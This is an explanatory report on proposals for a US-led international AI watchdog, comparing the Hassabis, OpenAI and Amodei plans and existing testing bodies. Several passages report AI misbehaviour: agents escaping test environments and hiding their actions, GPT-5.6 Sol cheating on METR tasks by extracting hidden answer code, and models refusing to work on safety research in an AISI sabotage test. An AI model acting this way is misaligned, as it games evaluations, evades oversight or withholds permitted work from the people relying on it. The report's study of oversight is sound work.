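# Could a standing US-led international AI watchdog be built, and how would it work with European and other governments?

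## What would an international AI watchdog do, and who tests frontier models now?

An international AI watchdog is a proposed organisation, answerable to several governments, that would set safety standards for the most capable AI models and examine them before release. As of early December 2026, no such organisation exists. In June and July 2026, the heads of three large AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the United States to lead such an effort. The proposal is usually for a standing body, which, unlike a summit, would have its own staff, budget and continuing mandate.

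### Why governments want to see a model before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes. The ways a program that reads X-rays can fail are mostly limited to that task, whereas a frontier model can write software, answer chemistry questions and, as an agent (a model that carries out a chain of steps on its own, using a browser or other software), act on computer systems. When training ends, not even the developer has a full list of what the model can do. Because the most capable models keep changing, every law or proposal has to define which models it covers, and these definitions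 differ.

Officials worry mainly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The cyber risk is the simplest, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can find them for attackers too. Anthropic described its Mythos model as far ahead of others in cybersecurity, which alarmed governments, banks and utility companies in spring 2026, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The biological fear is that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. British government testers got AI systems to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Someone would still have to make those instructions work in a laboratory, so such a test measures the model's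 safeguards more than the size of the danger.

Loss of control means that an AI system does things that nobody asked for and that people struggle to notice or stop. In August 2026, Eastern Eye reported on tests in which AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions, all without being told to.

One reason to test AI models before release is that release can be hard to undo. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone can then run or change it. The Commons committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their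 systems meet them. Pre-release testing lets outsiders check that judgement before the public can use the model.

Testing a model shortly before launch doesn't cover what happens during development. The incidents listed by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee include AI agents breaking out of test environments, which can happen months before a model's launch date. The committee therefore wants safeguards to apply during development as well, which would involve a watchdog much more in a company's internal work than pre-launch testing does.

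### Four different jobs

A "watchdog" can be a body that sets standards, tests models, verifies that companies follow the rules, or enforces the rules when they don't. One narrow concern, for example, would be that Heron, a hypothetical company's model, might help someone grow a dangerous pathogen.

Setting a standard means writing down what is acceptable before anyone examines Heron. The standard needs a procedure and a number. For example, it might give skilled attackers two weeks to get round the safeguards on 200 dangerous questions, and allow the model at most two usable answers. Part of that is technical, but setting the limit at two rather than twenty means deciding how much risk the public should carry. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee wants ministers to make that decision because they answer to Parliament. Industry groups also work on standards.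 OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from June 2026, describes a new foundation, Appia, which is meant to turn international standards into practical criteria that an outside assessor can check.

Testing measures how Heron actually performs. Evaluators run it through a test harness, which is the software, tools and settings through which a model operates in a test. They use a held-out test, meaning they keep the questions secret from the company so that nobody can train Heron to pass. If the attackers get 12 usable answers, the tester records that number and how they got them. The tester's job ends there, even though 12 is more than two, because a body that only tests has no say in what happens next.

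Now suppose the company adds a filter, reports that the count has dropped to one, and releases Heron. Verification means checking that this is true and stays true. A verifier would check whether the public version is the one that passed, whether the filter is on for business customers as well as in the free app, and whether it is still on after the next update. This resembles an audit more than an exam, because it requires access to the company's systems and records over months.

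The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows what happens when no one is responsible for this job. Six US companies signed the voluntary agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026, promising internal evaluations, external audits and board-level oversight. More than five weeks later, the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor whether they kept those promises, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

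Enforcement starts when verification reveals a problem, such as the company having switched the filter off for its largest customers. An enforcer can fine the company or order Heron off the market. It can also act earlier through a market-access condition, a rule that a product must pass a test before anyone may sell it in a country. The enforcer can be a government department or a self-regulatory organisation, a private body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves.

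One institution can do several of these jobs. The US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. The Associated Press contrasts this with the thin arrangements for AI. The Commons committee would prefer to split the jobs, leaving testing with Britain's existing institute and creating a separate regulator with legal powers to require independent verification, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment. One argument for the split is that companies have a reason to show a tester less if they know its findings can lead directly to a ban. But the regulator would then depend on another body for technical skill that few people have.

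### Three meanings of "US-led"

"US-led" is just as loose. It can mean that the United States founds and hosts the body, drafting the charter and providing offices and much of the money, and is then a member on whatever terms the charter gives it. It can also mean that an American chairs the body while other governments vote, so the United States steers the agenda but can still be outvoted. Or it can mean that the United States has control through its market and technology. Most of the leading frontier labs are American, American firms design most of the chips that train the models, and few developers can do without American customers. Washington could attach conditions to the use of its market, models or chips, and other countries would have to deal with the effects whether or not they had joined the body.

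Suppose France wants a limit of zero usable answers from Heron and the United States would accept two. In a body that the United States hosts, France can argue for zero under the charter's rules. In a body with an American chair and equal votes, France can win with a majority. If the United States exercises control through access, there is no vote, and France can only keep Heron out of its own market. Hosting and chairing can easily be combined, and both give other governments some share in the decision, whereas control through access gives them only what Washington chooses to offer.

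The mandate of the existing US testing office leans towards control, or at least away from neutral chairmanship. As of late November 2026, the tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The US government could change this mandate, but as written it gives European officials some reason to ask whose interests a US chair would serve.

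### Who does the work now

That office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It was renamed after an executive order in late September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

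CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what the model can do if the safeguards fail. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

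Of the four jobs, CAISI does testing, and it helps industry write voluntary standards. It doesn't enforce anything and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. It can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission, and it has published assessments of two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The broader US framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is also voluntary. It was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

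CAISI also has a small budget and no permanent head, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, which put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report said CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but that may be too strong. NIST's news list in mid-November included guidance, under the office's new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The missing publications seem to be reports on how particular models performed, which Congress had also asked about in August.

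It is also unclear who directs the office. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a story in The Information that three senior staff would move to the White House, citing an unnamed official there. Some critics fear that politics will bias the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, and it has 120 days to make recommendations.

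Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 it reported having £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after launch and gives away some of its testing software. It also does research, for instance on how to keep control of a system that doesn't behave as intended. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under that department's *Machinery of Government changes*.

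UK AISI mainly tests models, but it is starting to work on standards. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI cannot compel developers to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it highly effective but note that it relies on the frontier labs' goodwill, and they consider its early access to models under threat. Cooperation may not stay voluntary. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government tabled a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

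The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. It mainly handles verification and enforcement, checking whether developers meet their duties under the Act. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The Office also helps with standards through a voluntary code of practice. But the Act leaves routine testing to developers, who don't need the Office's approval before releasing a model. The Office's authority covers models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

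### What is missing between countries

The two institutes with the most hands-on experience of unreleased models work by invitation, and the office with legal powers doesn't routinely test models before release. Above the national and EU level, governments have no agreed limit for a model like Heron to meet, and no international inspectorate can ask to see it. Ten other countries have institutes resembling UK AISI, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. A network links the national institutes, but they have no general system of mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. OpenAI argues for something close to this, a network whose members use shared methods and recognise trusted evidence from one another. Today, if testers in London got 12 dangerous answers out of Heron, they could warn the company and tell their counterparts in Washington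 and Tokyo, but nobody in either capital would have a duty to act on the warning.

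## Who has proposed a US-led body, and how do the proposals differ?

Three company heads called for US leadership in June and July 2026, and each of their proposals would close a different part of this gap. Hassabis wants a new American standards body funded mostly by the industry. Altman wants a US-led international forum. Amodei wants both a US agency that can block dangerous models and a coalition of democracies.

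They published these plans within five weeks of one another, while the US government was improvising controls on AI models. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It also showed other governments that they could suddenly lose access to American models, which helps to explain why Altman's plan offers access.

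### Hassabis: an American body that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis asks the United States to create a "Standards Body" similar to FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should hold most of the seats, and suggested winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

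The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily hand over such models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

The plan is therefore weak in its voluntary stage and strong in its mandatory one. The hypothetical Heron gave 12 usable answers against a limit of two. Its maker could still release it in the voluntary stage, but in the mandatory stage the maker would lose its American customers until it fixed the problem. Hassabis sets no date for the move to the mandatory stage and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

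The most far-reaching power in Hassabis's plan would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs, "if deemed necessary", should the situation become serious enough. He gives this power half a sentence, and doesn't say who would make that judgement or what would happen to a lab that carried on.

In July he hoped to see the body at work before the end of the year. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He says he will spend more time on policy, and he still calls for international standards.

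### Altman and OpenAI: a forum that offers access

Altman's proposal has changed several times, especially on China's role. In July 2024 he told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" so that a democratic vision of AI would prevail over an authoritarian one. In February 2026 he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI supported a US-led governance body with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), a second-hand account of that report, adds that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and give rival powers a place to talk.

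A month later, the proposed membership was narrower. After the G7 summit lunch in France on 17 June, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described a forum for "the different democratic countries". He hoped its standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models, as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports.

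Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Read literally, that would admit China if China followed the rules. But according to the summary in Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards*, the technology would go to "allies".

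It isn't obvious how a forum could deliver this access, because companies own the models and the US government can stop them from serving foreigners, as it did in June. The offer would mean little unless Washington promised not to cut off members who kept to the rules, and Altman cannot make that promise. It is also unclear how the rules would be enforced. SiliconANGLE points out that companies train models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into, unlike the aircraft and nuclear plants that inspectors can examine.

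OpenAI has been much more specific about the United States itself. Its 2 June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISI permanent, fund it from the federal budget and require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under these rules, Heron's maker could release the model with 12 usable answers, provided it told the public.

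In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) treats a federal law of this kind as the foundation for the international framework. OpenAI was asking for more by September, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national rules and for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

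On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

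A rule that nobody may pass a threshold without proof comes close to the veto that OpenAI ruled out in June. OpenAI now wants shared rules on when to stop, but it hasn't yet said who would apply them. Altman and Brockman don't name a body to check the proof, and Lehane doesn't name one that could order a slowdown.

### Amodei: a power to block, and a coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. A qualified outside tester would check any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The checks would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner.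 The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

If the results were bad enough, the government could block Heron's release or reverse it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's, whose evaluator has no such power. Amodei wants to limit the power to these four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, since a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

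In June he did not ask for control over development itself. He wrote that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that tougher measures could wait until then. On 30 November he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use its latest model to train the next.

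Amodei separately proposes an international coalition that would start with democracies. Their governments would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. As part of this, he wants to tighten existing US controls on exports to China. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI and help defend one another. Unlike Altman, he doesn't explicitly offer members access to models.

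The coalition would have no regulator of its own. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so American and French authorities would each judge Heron under compatible standards but could reach different decisions. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he would admit less naturally aligned countries once they met the coalition's standards, so China could in principle join.

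### The plans side by side

The table shows the plans as they stood in early December 2026. "Not stated" means that the proposal leaves the point open.

| | Hassabis | Altman and OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | A US body; no stated seats for other governments | Governments, independent experts and others | A US regulator at home; a coalition abroad, starting with democracies |
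| **Funding** | Mostly industry | Forum: not stated. CAISI: federal budget | Not stated |
| **Who decides** | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | Forum: not stated. In the US, the developer decides on release after CAISI's evaluation | The US government, after outside testing; abroad, each country for itself |
| **Voluntary or binding** | Voluntary at first, then a condition for the US market | Forum: access depends on following the rules. In the US, a compulsory test without a veto | Binding under US law; coordination between sovereign states abroad |
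| **Power to slow development** | The body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs | Shared standards on when to slow or stop; no body named to apply them | The US government could order a temporary halt |
| **Place of China** | No role in running the body; Chinese frontier models would need a pass for the US market | A member in the May report; "democratic countries" in June; unclear since | Outside, without advanced chips; could join if it met the standards |
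| **What members receive** | Nothing specified for governments; labs gain entry to the US market | Access to models, standards, analysis of risks | Chips and chipmaking equipment, economic benefits, mutual defence |

Hassabis considers his plan "very compatible" with Amodei's ideas and with some of Altman's, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. He has a good case about Amodei's ideas. Once Hassabis's tests became compulsory, either plan would keep a dangerous model off the American market, and the main difference would be whether a board or the government made the decision. His plan fits OpenAI's blueprint much less well, because the blueprint does not grant the power to keep dangerous models off the market.

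Rival executives were nevertheless quick to praise Hassabis's plan. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, called it "a good starting point for discussions". But neither man committed himself to a body that could keep his own models off the market.

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report in The Information that the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. She writes that the labs had first wanted federal oversight but were now planning their own body.

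### What would make Hassabis's body international

The name "global watchdog" for Hassabis's plan comes largely from the press. Axios used "U.S.-led global AI watchdog" in its headline and Bloomberg wrote of an "international watchdog", but Hassabis uses neither phrase in his essay. He describes an American institution whose rules could cover frontier models "no matter their country of origin". Its reach abroad would come from the size of the American market. He calls it a starting point for shared international standards and says it would "ideally" spur other countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks.

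He had sounded a little more international at the G7, where he asked for a US-led standards body that "ideally works with close cooperation with the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Cooperation would still involve other democracies much less than membership would.

The body would first need governments as members, a founding agreement and a voting rule to become an international institution. Axios mentions government representatives on the board, but they are presumably American officials, because the body would answer to the US government. A French minister who thought the limit for Heron was too loose could not vote against it.

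The body's findings would also need to have effect outside the United States. Each member would have to require a pass for sale in its own market, or at least agree to act on a failure. Otherwise Heron could fail the tests in Washington and go on sale in Paris the same week. Members would need the right to see the detailed test results too, including parts too sensitive to publish, because no government will ban a popular product based only on a pass-or-fail result from abroad.

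Funding and the power to slow development would cause more trouble. If American companies paid most of the costs, other governments would be relying on a watchdog funded by the firms they were worried about. Contributions from member states would reduce that dependence. The body would also need a rule about who can call a slowdown. If Washington could call one alone, allies might suspect it of timing the slowdown to suit American companies, but requiring every member to agree might delay it until it was too late to be useful.

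Brookings, a Washington think tank, would add civil society to the process and have governments oversee it, and it insists that the result be enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them, and the Basel rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. The international group needs no police powers of its own in either case. Hassabis's body could likewise remain a small technical organisation, as long as its members were willing to punish those who ignored it.

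Unlike the standards body, Altman's forum would include governments, but so far it has no testers, budget or way of reaching a decision. The two plans could be combined, with the standards body running the tests and the forum giving other countries a say in the limits. Someone would still have to decide whether the forum could overrule the American board.

### Would the industry capture its own supervisor?

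The most common objection is that the companies would pay for their supervisor and help write its rules. Brookings, which lists Google and Meta among its donors, called the companies' G7 pitch "obviously self-serving". It argued that they want one set of rules across many countries because a single market is worth more to them, and that they would prefer to limit the standards to technical questions, leaving out how they treat competitors and customers. Such limits would give the public "the appearance of accountability but without substance".

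Hassabis answers that independent members would hold most of the board seats, the federal government would oversee the body, and it would eventually write its own held-out tests without the labs' help. He can also point to CAISI's small public budget, since a tester that cannot afford computing power or good engineers depends on the companies in another way. Lehane adds that frontier labs largely set their own rules today, so even an imperfect outside supervisor would take some power away from them.

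These answers are reasonable, but they depend on who would appoint the independent members and whether a company that disliked a finding could stop paying, and Hassabis doesn't say. A fee fixed by law and a board chosen by public officials would meet much of the objection. The plan for an industry-led authority moves away from such public control, at least for now, since OpenAI is prepared to start "with or without government support". OpenAI says that industry-led standards would complement federal rules, not replace them. Even independent technical experts, including Turing Award winners, have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

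The same arrangement could also make the supervisor strict in a way that favors large firms. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. He argued that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that a big lab can absorb because it sells a single family of models, but that they don't work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

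The usual reply is that small developers would be exempt. Hassabis leaves out models below the frontier, Amodei would test only models above a threshold of computing power, and OpenAI would confine its rules to a handful of well-resourced labs. This answers most of Sacks's complaint about custom models, but it helps a successful start-up less, because once its model crosses the threshold, the company faces costs that Google can bear more easily. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, and the established labs would be advising on where to set it. Exempting smaller models also carries a safety risk. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

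### Would foreign developers submit to it?

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubts that foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, would submit to American approval. The only motive it finds in his essay is access to the US market, which matters less to a company that sells mostly in China than to one with many American customers. Beijing has also called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions. A Chinese lab that submitted to American approval would go against its own government's policy.

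Hassabis also suggests that labs would want to be tested because it would show that they matter. He told Axios that the frontier label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". That might attract a young company trying to win corporate customers, but it is unlikely to persuade a firm whose government is promoting a rival body.

A US-led body wouldn't always need the developer's consent to test a model. It could test open-weight Chinese models, as CAISI already does, and the United States could then act on the findings within its borders. OpenAI, for instance, wants to ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation.

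But this can happen only after release, when copies are already circulating, and an American ban doesn't stop users elsewhere. Hassabis himself expects the problem to grow, telling Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, a single capable developer that stays outside the body could undo much of what it achieves with the others.

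Amodei relies instead on restricting access to chips. He argues that developers who cannot buy the best hardware will fall behind, and that their governments will lose more and more by staying out of the coalition. This doesn't require any Chinese company to volunteer for a test, but it does require allies to give up sales to China, and the allies that make chip equipment would lose the most. A new American measure to curb China's access to chips, which Amodei supports, is already meeting opposition in the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, according to The National.

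## How would the body test and approve a model?

Hassabis describes how a model would go from its first benchmark scores to sale in the United States. He covers some of the steps in a single sentence. If the hypothetical Heron followed this route, its progress would soon depend on decisions that he hasn't assigned to anyone.

### From first score to launch

The body would first have to establish whether Heron is subject to review. Benchmarks are standard scored tests, and Hassabis doesn't say whether Heron has to reach the threshold on all of them or only some, or who runs them. Presumably its maker does, because nobody else has the model yet. A company that wants to avoid review then has a reason not to try hard for a high score, so the body would need the right to rerun the tests.

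Once Heron qualifies, Hassabis would encourage its maker to publish technical details of the model, secure its own systems, vet key staff and fund safety research.

The next step is the review before release. Hassabis's 30 days are a maximum, so Heron's maker could hand the model over on a Friday and launch it on the Monday. He also doesn't specify which version the maker must supply. Testers learn most when they can compare the finished model with one that has no safeguards. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had both when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

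The body would test for national security risks with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, government research centres that include the designers of American nuclear weapons. Their staff can work with weapons secrets that a private board shouldn't hold. The cyber test could follow one used by Britain's AISI. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test in which a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, is hidden in a simulated computer system and the model has to hack its way to it. The biological test could be the 200 dangerous questions from Heron's example standard.

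Tests for deception are less settled. Hassabis suggests looking for agents that try to bypass their guardrails. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants within an AI lab. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with such research. A pass-or-fail test would need a rule for refusals, which aren't sabotage but leave testers without any work to inspect.

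Then somebody has to decide whether Heron passes. Hassabis gives no pass mark and doesn't say whether the board, the testers or a federal agency would set one. The mark would have to take into account how well the safeguards hold and who gets access to the model, as well as how it scores on dangerous skills. A model that is good at finding software flaws is also useful to the people who repair them, and a mark based on skill alone would fail the most capable models.

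The plan has no appeals process. A company that thought the testers had miscounted would need its case heard within days, because if a ruling took three months, few customers might still want the model.

Hassabis proposes renewing the tests, perhaps every quarter, and dropping those that models have mastered. At first the body would develop the tests in consultation with the labs, and later it would switch to its own held-out tests. But frequent renewal makes results harder to compare. If Heron fails in March and a rival passes a new test in April, Heron's maker will ask whether the rival was safer or the test was easier. The body could keep some old questions in each new test, but then it would have to keep them secret for longer.

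Even in the mandatory stage, which assumes that Washington has a legal way to make passing compulsory, a model would need to pass only if a company wanted to release it. The company could use a model internally for months to write code and run experiments without it having to pass. After a release, labs would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities, but Hassabis doesn't say which updates would require a new test.

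### Where would the line run?

The whole procedure depends on the threshold, because any model below it is exempt. A model's score can change greatly with the test harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, features designed by OpenAI also let it keep its hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. The testers also varied how much reasoning the model did.

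| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the body set its threshold at 80%, Astra would be exempt at every setting in the Standard harness and frontier-class at every setting in the other. With a 50% threshold, Astra would still be exempt at the three lowest settings in the Standard harness, but frontier-class at the three highest. The threshold therefore has to specify the harness, the reasoning effort and how much money the testers may spend (the best Standard run cost about $26,000).

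ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the other measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A safety body should care more about the second, since a criminal will use the best set-up available, but it then relies on the developer to supply that set-up. OpenAI did so willingly in July, when it was unhappy with GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the gain to letting the model retain its reasoning and condense its history. A company that hoped to stay below a regulatory threshold would have no reason to look for such settings.

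Combining many benchmarks into one number would make the line depend less on any single test, but it would still leave close cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In a 2026 edition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.6. A line at 160 would separate them, but it falls within both models' uncertainty ranges, which are 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable and 156.4 to 165.9 for GPT-5.5. The body could review every model whose range reaches the line. It would then review some models unnecessarily, but that is probably a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous model untested.

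Sometimes the uncertainty is so large that this doesn't help. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's software tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 40 hours for the first figure and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

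With a threshold of 48 hours, the decision on GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended entirely on the rule for handling cheating. METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of existing models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This approach seems sensible, but it would be hard to defend against a company whose product had just lost access to the American market.

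METR also acknowledges that its independence was limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. An official tester would need the right to report a failure without the developer's consent.

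### Is 30 days too long or too short?

The leading frontier model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year.

A 30-day wait is about 60% of seven weeks, which is long enough to matter to a lab. If every lab waits 30 days, every launch moves back equally and the order stays the same. A lab falls behind if it submits its model and a competitor doesn't. That could easily happen in the voluntary stage, or at any time if the competitor is a foreign developer that sells mainly outside the United States. The launch slips by less than 30 days if the lab uses the wait to do its own final checks.

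Thirty days may be too short for the testers. They have to run the tests and then read through what the model did, because a score doesn't show whether the model cheated. AISI warns that pressure on outside evaluators to keep pace with faster releases could make this checking hard to do properly. If Heron fails on day 25, its maker also needs time to repair the safeguards, and the testers need time to attack them again. Hassabis doesn't say what happens if testing isn't finished within 30 days. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, but that gives a developer in a hurry a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly.

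Renewing the tests quarterly is also slow by the same standard. With a median of seven weeks between changes, the leading model would typically change once or twice between sets of tests. The body would probably have to replace some tests as soon as a new model mastered them, without waiting for the quarterly renewal.

### Can testers trust what they see?

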